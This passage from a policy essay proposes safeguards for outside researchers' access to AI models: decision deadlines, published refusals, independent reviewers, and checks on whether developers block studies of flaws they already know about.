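Each decision needs a deadline, because a slow approval can do as much damage as a refusal. If the deception team waits eight months for permission, the company may have replaced the model, and journalists and regulators may have lost interest. The European Union's Code of Practice normally limits delays to 30 business days. A contract could treat silence after that date as consent and allow more time only for a named flaw that engineers are still fixing. Initial proposals also need a deadline, after which no reply counts as a refusal.

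Developers could publish their refusals, giving the topic, the access requested and the reason for each. Proposals that describe dangerous methods would need a vaguer summary, and applicants should be able to withhold their names. Activists could inflate the number of refusals by submitting hopeless proposals, which is a reason to have independent reviewers rate the proposals first. The most informative entries would be proposals that the reviewers rated highly and the developer refused.

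A regulator or an embedded assessor, who would have the necessary access, could also test the refusals by running a sample of the refused studies. In the invented example, 20 approved studies would produce about five or six reports of a flaw, while 20 refused studies would produce 12 or 13, a difference visible even in such a small sample. An easier check would be to search the company's internal records to see whether it already knew about the flaws that the refused applicants wanted to study.

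Moving the decision to reviewers outside the company removes both the motive for bias and the inside knowledge that makes it effective. Reviewers who do not know which flaws are real cannot select against them, even if they favor the company. If they approved half of the proposals in the example without that knowledge, 45% of the approved studies would report a flaw, the same share as if every study had run.

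A developer could still use its inside knowledge to influence an outside panel through the technical advice it gives. It might say that certain records do not exist, or would take a year to prepare, and do so more often for studies it fears. The remedy is to publish this advice in writing, as the YODA Project does with drug companies' assessments. If the company later gives the same records to another team, as Meta apparently did with its network data, the first team can show the discrepancy and ask the panel to reopen its request.
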